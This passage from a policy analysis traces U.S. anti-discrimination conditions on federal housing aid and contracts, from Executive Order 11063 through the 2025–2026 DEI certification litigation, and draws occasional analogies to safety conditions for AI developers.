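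In *Ming v. Horgan*, a California trial court ruled for a Black buyer after a builder and the builder's real estate agents refused to consider his application. The court based the buyer's constitutional right on the government's heavy involvement in the housing, and approved his argument that when someone takes money from the federal treasury, "a little democracy necessarily clings to whatever is withdrawn".

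The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights took this ruling to mean that the agencies violated the Constitution if they did not require nondiscrimination. That reading goes somewhat further than the ruling, which gave a buyer a right against a builder but did not order FHA to change its rules. A California trial court also could not bind the rest of the country. The two decisions did not conflict on the narrower question of FHA's power, and neither judge suggested that FHA had to keep insuring builders who discriminated.

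By 1961 Hardy thought FHA could, without any new law, require nondiscrimination from its approved lenders, though some might reduce their FHA business or leave the program. But he said FHA would not impose that rule, or an open occupancy requirement on builders, without a directive from Congress or the executive branch.

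## Executive Order 11063 and the homes it covered, 1962–1968

On November 20, 1962, President Kennedy signed Executive Order 11063, the directive that FHA's commissioner had said he needed. It was the first national ban on refusing Black buyers in newly insured housing, and it applied even in states that had no fair housing law. But it didn't cover conventional loans, which by then paid for most houses, and FHA rarely punished builders who violated it.

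### Why the order took two years

The 1960 Democratic platform promised an executive order on housing, which the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had recommended the year before. Kennedy said during the campaign that he could end discrimination in federally aided housing "by a stroke of the presidential pen". After he took office, months passed without an order, and people who were tired of waiting began to mail him pens. Time's *A Stroke of the Pen* describes protesters in Los Angeles who met him in August 1962 with placards telling him to pick up a pen.

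Time attributed the delay to concerns about votes in Congress and in the 1962 midterm elections. Kennedy was already having trouble getting bills through the House and did not want to anger its Southern members. Signing the order before the midterms might also have lost Democrats more votes in the South than it won them in the North, where most Black voters already supported him. Kennedy gave reporters a different reason in January 1962, saying he would act "in a way which will maintain a consensus", according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Addresses Delays on Negro Civil Rights*. The timing fits the electoral explanation better, since he signed two weeks after the midterms. He announced the order at a news conference that opened with news of the end of the naval quarantine of Cuba, according to the JFK Library's *20 November 1962*.

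According to von Hoffman's *The Origins of the Fair Housing Act of 1968*, the housing lawyer Charles Abrams sent Kennedy a draft order soon after the 1960 election that was much broader than the one Kennedy eventually signed. Abrams led the National Committee Against Discrimination in Housing, the main national group working on the issue. His draft would have banned discrimination in all federally assisted housing and by every lender that the federal government regulated or assisted. Kennedy left out the provision on lenders, which would have covered a large share of conventional loans.

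### What the order covered

Kennedy (1962), in *Executive Order 11063*, told federal agencies to take "all action necessary and appropriate" to prevent discrimination by race, color, creed or national origin. This applied to selling, renting and occupying homes, and to land for new ones. The government's connection to the property determined whether the ban applied:

| Housing or lending | When the ban applied |
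|---|---|
| Homes the government owned or operated | Always |
| Homes built with federal loans or grants | If the government agreed to the aid after the order |
| Homes with FHA insurance, a VA guarantee or similar backing | If the agency backed the loan after the order |
| Homes on land bought from a federally aided slum clearance agency | If the federal aid contract came after the order |
| Mortgage lending by banks and other lenders | Only for loans that the government insured or guaranteed after the order |

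Executive Order 11063 left lenders a good deal of freedom. A bank could not refuse a Black family an FHA loan because of race, but the order did not stop it from refusing the same family a conventional loan for the same reason.

Whether the order covered an insured home depended on the date of the loan, not the date of construction, so its wording covered an older house bought with a new FHA loan. Time, however, reported that the enforceable provisions did not apply to older houses. Covering them may have made little difference in practice, because the order let each agency write exemptions into its rules, and officials said on the day of the signing that sales by individual owners would probably be exempt. They also expected to exempt FHA-insured home improvement loans, according to Realtime1960s' *JFK Signs Bill Prohibiting Racial Discrimination in Federal Housing*. The main targets were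 developers and the owners of apartment buildings.

The order was much weaker on housing that already had federal backing. Agencies were to use their "good offices", meaning persuasion, to get owners to stop discriminating. They could also go to court, but only where existing law gave them a case. By 1961, FHA had insured nearly six million homes, along with apartment projects containing almost 900,000 units. The owner of an apartment building with a 1958 FHA mortgage could turn away Black tenants in 1965 without risking that insurance.

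Unlike the covenant rule, Kennedy's order took effect the day he signed it, so builders had no time to prepare. Agencies had thirty days to write their rules.

### Who could punish a violation

Under the order, an agency could cancel a contract with a violator, refuse further aid, or withdraw a lender's approval to make insured loans. It could also refer a case to the Attorney General, but the order provided no fines or prison terms.

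These powers fixed two problems with FHA's earlier agreements with the states. Under those agreements, FHA had to wait for a state's finding before acting, and it had never suspended a builder. Now it could act on its own findings anywhere in the country. The order also let one agency penalize a builder for breaking another agency's rules, so a builder whom FHA excluded could not simply switch to VA loans. In the earlier model, this raised L, the loss from exclusion, by removing the closest substitute for FHA insurance.

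Agencies also had to try "conference, conciliation, and persuasion" before penalizing a builder, and they could refuse further aid only until they were satisfied that the builder would comply. As under the state agreements, a builder could therefore discriminate until someone complained, then promise to change and keep the insurance.

Each agency was responsible for enforcing the order in its own programs. For builders that mostly meant FHA, which had long told the industry it was free to choose its customers. Kennedy also set up a President's Committee on Equal Opportunity in Housing, which included several cabinet members and the heads of the housing agencies. The committee could hold hearings, recommend policies and report to the president, but only the agencies could withdraw aid. Much of its work was educational. In one bulletin, the committee describes conferences in metropolitan areas,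 a pamphlet on how to organize them, and a bibliography.

Time thought the results would depend on how hard officials tried, and it expected Robert Weaver to try hard enough. Weaver, who ran the FHA's parent agency, was Black and had been the first president of the organization that Abrams now led.

### The bank regulators and conventional loans

At the end of 1960, Americans owed $160 billion in mortgage debt on nonfarm homes. Lenders supervised by four federal regulators held more than 60 percent of that debt. Many of their mortgages had no FHA or VA backing, so a rule for these lenders would have covered far more housing than a rule limited to FHA and VA loans.

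The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights asked all four regulators in 1961 whether they could require lenders to treat borrowers equally, and whether they should:

| Regulator | Did it have the authority? | Did it want a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Home Loan Bank Board (savings and loan associations) | Yes for most associations, according to its staff | Staff opposed one |
| Comptroller of the Currency (national banks) | Did not deny it | Gave no opinion, as it knew of no discrimination |
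| Federal Reserve (its member banks) | No | No |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (banks with insured deposits) | No | No |

The Home Loan Bank Board was the most willing to act against discrimination. On June 1, 1961, it adopted a resolution against discrimination by the lenders it supervised and told its examiners to report any they found. Six days later, its staff wrote a memorandum against a binding rule. The staff argued that examiners would need to know the race of every rejected applicant and the reason for the rejection, and would have to decide whether the lender should have made the loan. The staff thought that such a rule would be unenforceable and that recording race would itself separate borrowers by race.

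The Commission replied that a record of race would only give the examiner information the loan officer already had. It also pointed out that the government had reduced discrimination in federal jobs while forbidding racial records altogether.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC objected on principle to telling banks whom to lend to. William McChesney Martin, the Federal Reserve's chairman, wrote that race should not enter into business decisions, but he thought banks could properly consider "historical patterns in real estate values". Earl Cocke of the FDIC said more bluntly that a loan to a minority family might lower the value of nearby houses, and that a bank with many mortgages in the area would have to consider this. The Federal Reserve suggested that competition among lenders would protect qualified borrowers.

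Competition had not ended discrimination in mortgage lending in Chicago. A 1959 survey covered 243 savings and loan associations in the surrounding county. Only 21 of them, including the city's two Black-owned associations, had lent in the heavily Black South Side in the previous year. Only one white association had made a first loan to a Black family in a white area. The argument that house values fell when Black families moved in was also weaker than the regulators assumed. The economist Luigi Laurenti studied seven northern cities and told the Commission that his results cast great doubt on it. However, lenders and owners who all expected prices to fall could cause the fall by refusing loans and selling in a panic.

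The Commission had a reasonable argument that the FDIC had authority to act. Congress had told the agency to consider the "convenience and needs of the community" before it insured a bank, and minority families were part of the community. Still, the argument relied on general language that did not mention race.

These regulators would have been well placed to enforce a rule. The Comptroller's office examined every national bank at least three times in two years, and the FDIC carried out more than 10,000 examinations and investigations in 1956 alone. In 20 years the FDIC had taken formal action against only 177 banks, because banks usually fixed whatever an examiner criticized. FHA had no comparable system for examining builders' sales offices. The staff were right, though, that a refusal is harder to examine than a loan. The Federal Reserve said that supervisors had never looked at rejected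 applications, and Cocke warned that a loan committee could always say an applicant's credit was too weak.

The Commission still recommended that the president or Congress impose a rule on all supervised lenders. Its vice chairman, Robert Storey, dissented, arguing that private lenders were businesses and not "institutions for social reform". Another member, Robert Rankin, supported the rule for savings and loan associations in the Home Loan Bank System, because Congress had created that system to make home loans widely available, but not for every bank.

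The fear of losing Southern votes, which had delayed the order, is at least as likely to explain why Kennedy left out conventional loans as the regulators' refusal to cooperate. The regulators' answers show that a broader order would have met resistance and perhaps a lawsuit, especially since three of the four were independent agencies, which a president cannot direct as freely as a department. But their refusal does not explain why he also left out national banks, whose regulator was part of the Treasury and had not denied having the authority. Kennedy gave the chairman of the Home Loan Bank Board a seat on the new committee, but his order did not require the board to do anything about conventional loans.

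### How much housing the order reached

Executive Order 11063 covered barely 1 percent of the nation's housing, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Understanding Fair Housing* (1973). The commission's 1979 report, *The Federal Fair Housing Enforcement Effort*, puts the figure at less than 1 percent.

That estimate probably describes the order's early years or counts only new developments. The country had roughly 60 million homes, so 1 percent was about 600,000. At its 1949 pace of more than 250,000 mortgages a year, FHA would have backed loans on more than 600,000 homes within three years of the order, even without counting VA loans. Some of those loans would have financed exempt sales by individual owners, and some houses would have changed hands twice, but the covered share must have grown.

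The order reached much more of the current market. Time reported that conventional loans paid for three out of four one-family homes, which leaves about a quarter for FHA and the VA. A condition on new loans could therefore affect about a quarter of the homes families were buying while leaving nearly all existing neighborhoods unchanged.

The share had fallen to a quarter over many years. In 1949, FHA alone had inspected 36.4 percent of new private homes outside farms. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that builders and buyers had been moving to conventional loans for years before anyone asked builders to sell to Black families.

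Black buyers also used FHA loans, which the order covered, less than other buyers did. Weaver told the Commission in 1961 that most Black-owned lenders preferred conventional loans to FHA loans, and that Black real estate brokers relied heavily on conventional financing to sell existing houses. Buyers seldom asked for other kinds of financing.

### Sales to Black families

The best evidence of the order's results comes from the FHA. In July 1967, the directors of its local offices surveyed subdivisions built since the order, which contained more than 400,000 houses. Builders had sold 3.3 percent of those houses to Black families.

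The 3.3 percent bought by Black families comes to about 13,000 houses. Black Americans made up roughly a tenth of the population, so a proportional share would have been about 40,000. The result was perhaps a little better than from 1946 to 1959, when by one estimate minority families could buy less than 2 percent of new FHA-insured homes. But the earlier figure covers homes available to all minorities, while the later one covers only homes that Black families bought. The 1967 average could also hide a lot of segregation, since a few subdivisions built for Black buyers and hundreds of all-white ones could together produce 3.3 percent.

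Builders' refusals only partly explain the low figure. Many Black families could not afford a new house in the suburbs, and some who could did not want to face hostile neighbors or live far from relatives. Von Hoffman describes a campaign in New York City to help minority families move to mostly white neighborhoods. It placed eighty families in its first fifteen months, although fair housing laws covered almost all homes in the city. Even a perfectly enforced order might therefore have produced well under 40,000 sales in its first years.

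But FHA's enforcement was far from perfect. The Commission found that FHA had debarred only a few builders, even in the most blatant cases. Von Hoffman writes that the agency was still approving segregated developments in the late 1960s. In 1967, more than four years after the order was issued, Abrams's old organization published an attack titled *How the Federal Government Builds Ghettos*. Weaver responded by ordering his senior officials to meet the nondiscrimination requirements or answer to him.

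FHA debarred few builders, but it did not inspect them the way bank regulators inspected banks. A lack of penalties can be a sign of success when examiners visit often and businesses fix the problems they find. A buyer who was told that a house had already been sold often had no way to know whether that was true, and might never complain. With so few penalties and so few sales to Black families, it is more likely that p, the chance of punishment, was low.

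### What builders expected

In a 1962 survey of 6,000 builders, 42 percent expected an order against discrimination to harm their plans. Apart from their own prejudice or their customers', builders had some reason to worry, because local governments could make building very difficult for anyone who planned to sell to families of every race. A Long Island builder told the Commission in 1959 that approval of a development plan could take more than a year instead of a month or two, and that inspectors could become unusually strict.

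In the 1950s, the United Auto Workers tried to build homes open to all its members near a new Ford plant in Milpitas, California. The first builder lost four sites and about $17,000 of his own money in almost a year. The union found another site, but the day after workers poured the first foundation, the local sewer board raised the price of the sewer connection by about $90,000. The union eventually got 500 homes, 22 of them for Black families, after years of effort and with help from the state's attorney general.

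Kennedy's order did nothing about sewer boards, but it did give builders an excuse, since they could tell angry neighbors that federal rules left them no choice. The excuse would have worked better if the order had covered every builder. Conventional loans were exempt, so a nearby competitor who relied on them could still promise white families an all-white street. Partial coverage can thus raise C, the cost of complying, for everyone who is covered. A safety condition that bound only some AI developers could do the same, because a company that delayed a model for testing might lose customers to a rival that did not have to.

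The survey shows what builders feared but is poor evidence of how the order affected them. Few builders were excluded from FHA insurance and few Black buyers moved into white subdivisions, the two outcomes that would have hurt builders most. Builders who answered in 1962 did not know how leniently FHA would enforce the rule, and they had a reason to exaggerate while Kennedy was still deciding what to sign.

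Some builders may have switched to conventional loans to avoid the order. A fall in FHA's share of construction after 1962 would not prove that they did, because the share had already been falling and the decline had several other causes. Private mortgage insurance had been available again since 1957. The government also capped the interest rate on FHA and VA loans, so lenders were less willing to make them whenever market rates rose above the cap. In 1966, a credit squeeze cut homebuilding sharply across the country.

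Comparing states would be a fairer test than using national figures, which cannot separate the effect of builders avoiding the order from the effect of high interest rates. By 1961, seventeen states had some law against housing discrimination. The order changed little for builders in the states with the strictest laws, because they already had to sell to anyone. If builders were avoiding the order, FHA's share should have fallen fastest in states without such laws, while high interest rates should have reduced it everywhere.

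### Title VI and its exception for insurance

In Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Congress banned discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance, including public housing and slum clearance, and let agencies cut off funds to violators. Because this funding condition was in a statute, a later president could not revoke it by executive order.

However, Title VI did not cover mortgage insurance. Congress provided that nothing in the title "shall add to or detract from any existing authority" over programs that gave help through a contract of insurance or guaranty. This excluded FHA and VA loans, which had been the main subject of Kennedy's order. The wording also fits deposit insurance, so the FDIC could not use Title VI to regulate banks' conventional lending.

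Kennedy's order survived because Congress left agencies' existing authority intact. But FHA still depended on an executive order to bar builders from discriminating. The Commission estimated that Title VI covered less than half of 1 percent of the nation's housing. As of 1973, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which had taken over FHA in 1965, had never withdrawn funds under Title VI because of discrimination.

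### The Fair Housing Act and *Jones v. Mayer*

Fair housing groups first tried to get a broader order. They preferred this to a new law because a law would require a vote in Congress, which they might well lose. Von Hoffman writes that President Johnson's administration doubted that a broader order would be constitutional. In April 1966 the administration proposed a law instead. The House passed the bill that year, but it failed in the Senate, where the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, opposed its housing provisions.

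A second attempt looked likely to fail too. Then in early 1968 Dirksen agreed to support a bill with weaker enforcement and narrower coverage, and a presidential commission on the recent urban riots published a report that won over the last senators needed. The bill might still have died in a House committee, but after Martin Luther King was assassinated on April 4, the House passed it by a wide margin. Johnson signed it on April 11.

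The Fair Housing Act applied to builders, brokers, landlords and lenders whether or not they received federal help. It exempted small owner-occupied buildings and owners who sold a house without a broker or discriminatory advertising, but it still covered more than 80 percent of housing. It also banned discrimination in conventional mortgage loans and required all federal agencies to promote fair housing in their housing programs. These provisions gave the bank regulators the instruction from Congress that two of them had said they lacked, but the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Federal Civil Rights Enforcement Effort* (1974) concluded that they and the other agencies outside HUD had taken few significant actions.

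Two months after Johnson signed the act, the Supreme Court decided *Jones v. Mayer*. Joseph Lee Jones, a Black man, had sued a Missouri company in 1965 for refusing to sell him a home. He relied on an 1866 law that gives all citizens the same right as white citizens to buy and rent property. Two lower courts ruled against him, and the appeals court held that the law applied only to discrimination by a state.

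*Shelley* rested on the Fourteenth Amendment and so did not restrict private sellers. In *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), the Court relied instead on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and applies to private persons too. It held that the Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids private owners, as well as governments, to discriminate by race when they sell or rent property, and that Congress had the power to pass it. The law had no exemption for small landlords or owners who sold without a broker. But it dealt only with race, and no federal agency was responsible for enforcing it, so each buyer had to sue.

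| Rule | Share of housing covered | Main way to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 11063 (1962) | About 1% | Agency withdraws insurance or other aid |
| Title VI (1964) | Under 0.5% | Agency withdraws funds |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Over 80% | HUD tries to settle complaints; buyers or the Attorney General can sue |
| 1866 law, after *Jones* (1968) | All, for race | Buyer sues |

The two rules with broad coverage carried no financial penalty, unlike the two that covered very little housing. HUD could investigate a complaint under the 1968 act, but if the seller would not settle, HUD could only refer the case to the Justice Department. In the early 1970s, complaints took five months on average, by which time a family would usually have had to find another house.

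Agencies could have combined the rules. The 1968 act required them to use their housing programs to further fair housing, and FHA could still withhold insurance. In 1972, HUD began to require builders who wanted FHA's help to submit plans for marketing their houses to minority families. This condition was stricter than the one in Kennedy's order because builders now had to look for Black buyers as well as accept them.

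### Whether the order helped or delayed the 1968 act

The order shaped the text of the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In 1967, Johnson proposed to start with housing that the order already covered and extend the ban on discrimination to other homes in later years. The act followed a similar plan. For its first months it applied only to federally owned or assisted housing, and it used November 20, 1962, the date of Kennedy's order, as the cutoff for loans and grants. Von Hoffman also traces the duty to promote fair housing to the order, which an early version of the bill repeated in stronger terms.

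The order's failures may have helped too. Avoice, a history project of the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, recounts that Senator Edward Brooke called the order progress but said it did not cover the housing where most of the nation lived. Advocates had a harder time making that argument in 1961, when they could still hope that a president would solve the problem by executive order.

Arguably, the order also wasted time. Advocates spent almost two years getting it and then several more trying to expand it. Members of Congress who did not want to vote on housing could say that the president had already dealt with it. When Congress excluded insurance from Title VI in 1964, the order may have made that exclusion easier to accept.

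The order is unlikely to have delayed a fair housing law, however, because Congress was not close to passing one in those years. Congress left FHA insurance out of even the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and in 1966 the Senate rejected a fair housing bill that had the president's full support. By then, California's voters had approved a state constitutional amendment to protect owners who discriminated. The 1968 act passed because of a deal with Dirksen and the shock of King's death, and the order had little to do with either. The order probably made the act easier to draft but had little effect on when it passed.

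President Carter amended Executive Order 11063 in December 1980 but kept its basic structure. A copy of the federal regulations from August 2026 still includes 24 CFR Part 107, the Department of Housing and Urban Development's rules under the order, with sections on record-keeping, complaints and compliance reviews. The copy comes from a private website that may not reflect a recent repeal, so it does not prove that the rules are still in force.

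## Job discrimination rules for federal contractors and the legal limits on funding conditions

Presidents attached a much broader condition to federal contracts than to mortgage insurance. On March 6, 1961, twenty months before his housing order, Kennedy signed Executive Order 10925. It required government contractors to take active steps, which it called affirmative action, to hire and treat workers without regard to race, creed, color or national origin. President Johnson replaced it in September 1965 with Executive Order 11246, which stayed in force until January 2025.

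Kennedy's housing order, Executive Order 11063, exempted conventional loans. Johnson's order, by contrast, applied to all of a company's workplaces if it had a sizable federal contract, even those that did no federal work. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) cites a Labor Department estimate that such companies employed about a quarter of American workers.

### How the Labor Department enforced the order

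A company with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan for each workplace every year. The plan compared the workplace's employees with the qualified people the company could reasonably recruit. If the workplace had too few minority employees by that standard, the company set goals and dates for hiring more. From 1967 the rules also covered women. Companies only had to make a good faith effort to meet their goals, and a study of contractors in the 1970s found that they rarely did meet them.

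Thirteen federal agencies enforced the order at first, some much better than others. In 1978 President Carter moved their enforcement staff into one Labor Department office, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP). McFadden (2025), a critic who wanted the office abolished, writes in *‘Contradictory to Our Country’s Laws’* that the order let the department demand reports from contractors, investigate violations and rule on them.

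Contractors also had to keep records, by race, of job applicants and of everyone they hired, promoted or dismissed. FHA had no such records of home buyers, and the Home Loan Bank Board's staff had opposed collecting them for rejected borrowers.

OFCCP seldom used its strongest penalty, debarment, which bars a company from federal business. By 2001 the government had debarred only 43 companies, although by one estimate more than 500,000 had held contracts since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused even to write a plan or hand over personnel data, and most of the 43 later won reinstatement. When OFCCP found a violation, it usually sought a written promise or a settlement. In 2004, an unusually busy year, it reviewed 6,529 workplaces, about 1 percent of those covered, and its settlements brought $34.5 million to more than 9,000 workers.

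On those figures, a contractor's chance of exclusion over three decades was less than one in 10,000. FHA also punished very few builders, but contractors had more reason to comply. A good faith effort cost fairly little, the yearly records made neglect harder to hide, and a contractor could have to pay a settlement even if it wasn't debarred. Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, also cites survey evidence that fear of lawsuits or debarment deterred companies that OFCCP had not reviewed. In the earlier model, p should therefore be the chance of punishment that a company expects, which can be well above the actual chance.

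### Effects on Black employment

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination at all but the smallest private companies, whether or not they had federal contracts. Studies of Johnson's order therefore measure what the contract condition added to an existing law. Most rely on the counts of employees by race that larger companies must file with the government each year.

Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* compared more than 68,000 workplaces between 1974 and 1980 and found that minority and female employment grew faster at those subject to the order. But contractors may have differed from other companies in ways that would have produced the gap anyway. Kurtulus reduced this problem by following more than 100,000 companies between 1973 and 2003 and comparing each company's workforce in years with and without a contract. Kurtulus also accounted for trends in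 each industry and region.

Becoming a contractor raised the share of Black women in a company by 0.041 percentage points on average and the share of Black men by 0.040 points. In a company with 10,000 workers, that is about eight more Black employees.

Miller's estimate is roughly ten times as large. It comes from 36,030 workplaces that gained contractor status and later lost it between 1978 and 2004, in metropolitan areas where Black people made up at least 5 percent of working-age residents. The comparison group was 161,703 workplaces that never had contractor status. The Black share of employees at the future contractors showed no unusual trend before their first contract. It started to rise once they became contractors, and after five years it was 0.88 percentage points higher, or 88 people in a workforce of 10,000.

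Much of the difference between the two estimates may come from what companies did after their contracts ended. Suppose a warehouse raises the Black share of its workforce from 14 to 15 percent while it has a contract and keeps it there afterward. Comparing its contract years with all its other years counts some of the 15 percent years as years without the rule, which understates the gain. Kurtulus's own results show that the gains lasted after companies lost their contracts. The two studies also covered different places, and Kurtulus measured whole companies while Miller measured single workplaces.

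In Miller's data, the Black share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after a contract ended. A company that had hired Black workers only to keep its contract would be expected to stop at that point. Some might have continued in the hope of winning another contract, but former contractors were about as likely to get one as companies that had never had any, and the gains lasted equally well whether or not a company won another contract.

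Miller suggests that the order pushed companies to get better at judging applicants. They might have trained personnel staff, developed job tests, or built ties with schools and employment agencies, and these investments would have stayed useful without a contract. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and Miller could not rule out others, such as managers changing their minds about Black workers.

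A safety condition might last in the same way if complying gives an AI developer something useful, such as automated tests it can run on later models. A required thirty-day wait before each release would produce nothing to reuse, and the developer could stop waiting when the contract ended.

The order's effect eventually faded, though the studies disagree about when. Kurtulus found the fastest gains in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Reagan administration then tried to revoke the order, failed, and weakened enforcement instead. OFCCP's budget fell by 20 percent between 1979 and 1985, and a review of the Los Alamos laboratory that should have taken 60 days took five years. Miller, however, found sizable effects even after those cuts.

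Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, found no positive effect on the Black share of workers at companies that came under the order between 2001 and 2014. According to the Census Bureau version of the paper, they followed Miller's method, using census records that link workers to employers. They also studied workplaces that OFCCP had audited and found a gap between complying with the rules as written and changing who worked there.

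The order probably raised the Black share of a typical contractor's workforce for a time, by less than one percentage point over five years. The evidence for this effect is stronger than any available for the FHA rules. But by the 2000s companies seem to have learned to produce the required plans without changing whom they hired, much as builders could drop racial covenants without selling to Black families.

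### The 2025 revocation and the new certifications

President Trump revoked Johnson's order on January 21, 2025, with Executive Order 14173. On January 24 the acting labor secretary halted enforcement and gave OFCCP a week to tell contractors that their open cases had been closed, according to Fisher Phillips' *Feds Halt All Affirmative Action Enforcement Activity* (2025).

The Labor Department repealed the order's regulations in August 2026. Contractors still have duties toward disabled workers and veterans under separate statutes, as Duane Morris' *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026) explains. The department could weaken those duties but not abolish them, and it dropped a goal that people with disabilities make up 7 percent of a contractor's workers.

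Executive Order 14173 also added a condition to every federal contract and grant. The recipient must certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law. It must also agree that its compliance with that law is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

The word "material" comes from the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly make false statements to get federal money. The National Law Review notes that the government can recover triple damages under the act. A company that signs falsely can therefore lose more than the contract was worth, a risk that the earlier model did not include.

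Two sets of plaintiffs challenged the certification, with different results. In Maryland, Judge Adam Abelson blocked it nationwide in 2025, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him on February 6, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The judges accepted that the plaintiffs faced a real choice between changing their programs, signing and risking a false certification, and giving up federal money. But they reasoned that the certification only required the plaintiffs to obey existing law, which the First Amendment gives nobody a right to break. They wrote that the certification's coverage of "any programs", including those with no federal money, "gives us some pause, but not enough".

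The ruling was narrow because the plaintiffs had challenged the whole certification before the government enforced it against them. A recipient can still sue if officials try to punish it for a lawful program that they treat as illegal.

In Illinois, the nonprofit Chicago Women in Trades argued that the certification controlled its conduct outside its federal grants. Judge Matthew Kennelly barred the Labor Department from enforcing it in March 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Judge Restrains Liability for Alleged False DEI Certifications*. A later injunction also protected organizations that had not sued. Soon afterward, the Supreme Court warned against injunctions of that kind, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois notes in *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump* (2025).

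The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal in January 2026. Judge Ilana Rovner asked which DEI activities, if any, were still lawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Pressed on ‘Illegal’ DEI Initiatives at Seventh Circuit* (2026). The chief judge thought courts had ruled differently because some saw the certification as a rule about speech and others as a rule about conduct.

In March 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14398, which added a contract clause forbidding "racially discriminatory DEI activities" in connection with "the performance of work under this contract" (Federal Register, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*, 2026). The clause also binds subcontractors. If a company breaks it, agencies can cancel the contract and debar the company (Latham & Watkins, *Executive Order Proposes New Contract Clause Regarding DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*,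 2026).

Groups representing university faculty and minority business owners sued over the order in April, and on October 14 Judge Abelson declined to block it. Wiessner (2026), in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*, reports that Abelson reasoned that the order bans only intentional discrimination, which federal law already prohibits. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the ruling should reassure contractors because it confirmed that the clause governs only work on the contract that contains it. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., have a separate case before the same court.

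### Where a president gets the power to add contract terms

A president needs legal authority to put a policy into federal contracts. Most orders that do this rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, which lets the president set policies needed to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. Trump cited the act as authority for the 2026 order, and the plaintiffs in the April lawsuit argue that he exceeded that authority, according to Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors’ “Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities” Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* (2026).

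The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To fight inflation, President Carter had required companies with large federal contracts to follow his otherwise voluntary limits on wages and prices. Labor unions sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order. The court required a close enough connection between the president's policy and economical, efficient purchasing, and found one because holding down contractors' wages and prices would probably reduce what the government paid. It also warned that its decision did not give the president unlimited authority.

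Courts have generally accepted the contractor discrimination rules. In 1971 the Third Circuit upheld the Philadelphia Plan, which required builders on federally aided projects to set goals for minority hiring. The court reasoned that the government benefits when its contractors draw on the largest possible pool of workers. By then presidents had issued orders of this kind for three decades, and Congress had declined to stop them.

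Courts can reject a contract condition if its connection to federal purchasing is too remote. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Labor Department tried to apply Johnson's order to an insurer that sold workers' compensation policies to federal contractors. The Fourth Circuit rejected this because nothing showed that discrimination at the insurer raised the government's costs. A contract condition also cannot contradict a statute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against doing business with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed companies to hire permanent replacements.

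The hardest recent test came in September 2021, when President Biden required federal contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work on time and at lower cost. This argument resembled the reasoning in *Kahn*, but the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld orders blocking the mandate in at least some states. Judges objected that the same argument could justify almost any rule about workers' health, and wanted clearer permission from Congress for a policy affecting millions of people. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden in April 2023 but withdrew its decision after he ended the mandate, and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

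These rulings leave *Kahn* in force, but they make it risky for a president to justify a policy with a long chain of reasoning about how it will lower costs. A president who wants to use the Procurement Act for AI safety would do better to show how the rule affects the product or service the government is buying.

The act also has a practical limit. The 2026 clause probably does not cover grants or "other transaction agreements", according to the National Law Review's *DEI in the Crosshairs* (2026). Agencies can use these flexible agreements in place of ordinary contracts, often for new technology. A safety clause written only for ordinary contracts would not cover AI that the government obtained through such agreements.

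### What a condition may demand

Even when the government has authority to impose a condition, the Constitution limits what it can require in return for money. These limits differ for states and private recipients.

*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) is the main case on funding conditions for states. The Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and it set out requirements for such conditions. The spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, bear some relation to the purpose of the money, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The financial pressure also must not amount to compulsion. The Court found that losing 5 percent of highway money did not compel states, but in 2012 it held that threatening all of a state's Medicaid funding did.

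*Dole* would apply if Congress gave states money on the condition that they regulate AI. It does not directly protect companies, and the Court has not excused a private contractor from a condition merely because refusing would be expensive. Bloomberg Government's *Great Society to DEI Fury* reports that federal contracts were worth $809.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so refusing would be very expensive for many companies.

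Private recipients who challenge funding conditions rely mostly on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. It prevents the government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if the government could refuse the benefit. Most cases involve speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government could choose what its program paid for, and that a clinic could still offer the counseling through a separate program with other money.

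In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), by contrast, the Court struck down a funding condition. Congress had required groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups preferred to stay neutral so they could work with sex workers. The Court reasoned that a group cannot hold one belief while it spends federal money and another the rest of the time. As the Fourth Circuit summarized the decision in 2026, the government cannot "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the federal program itself".

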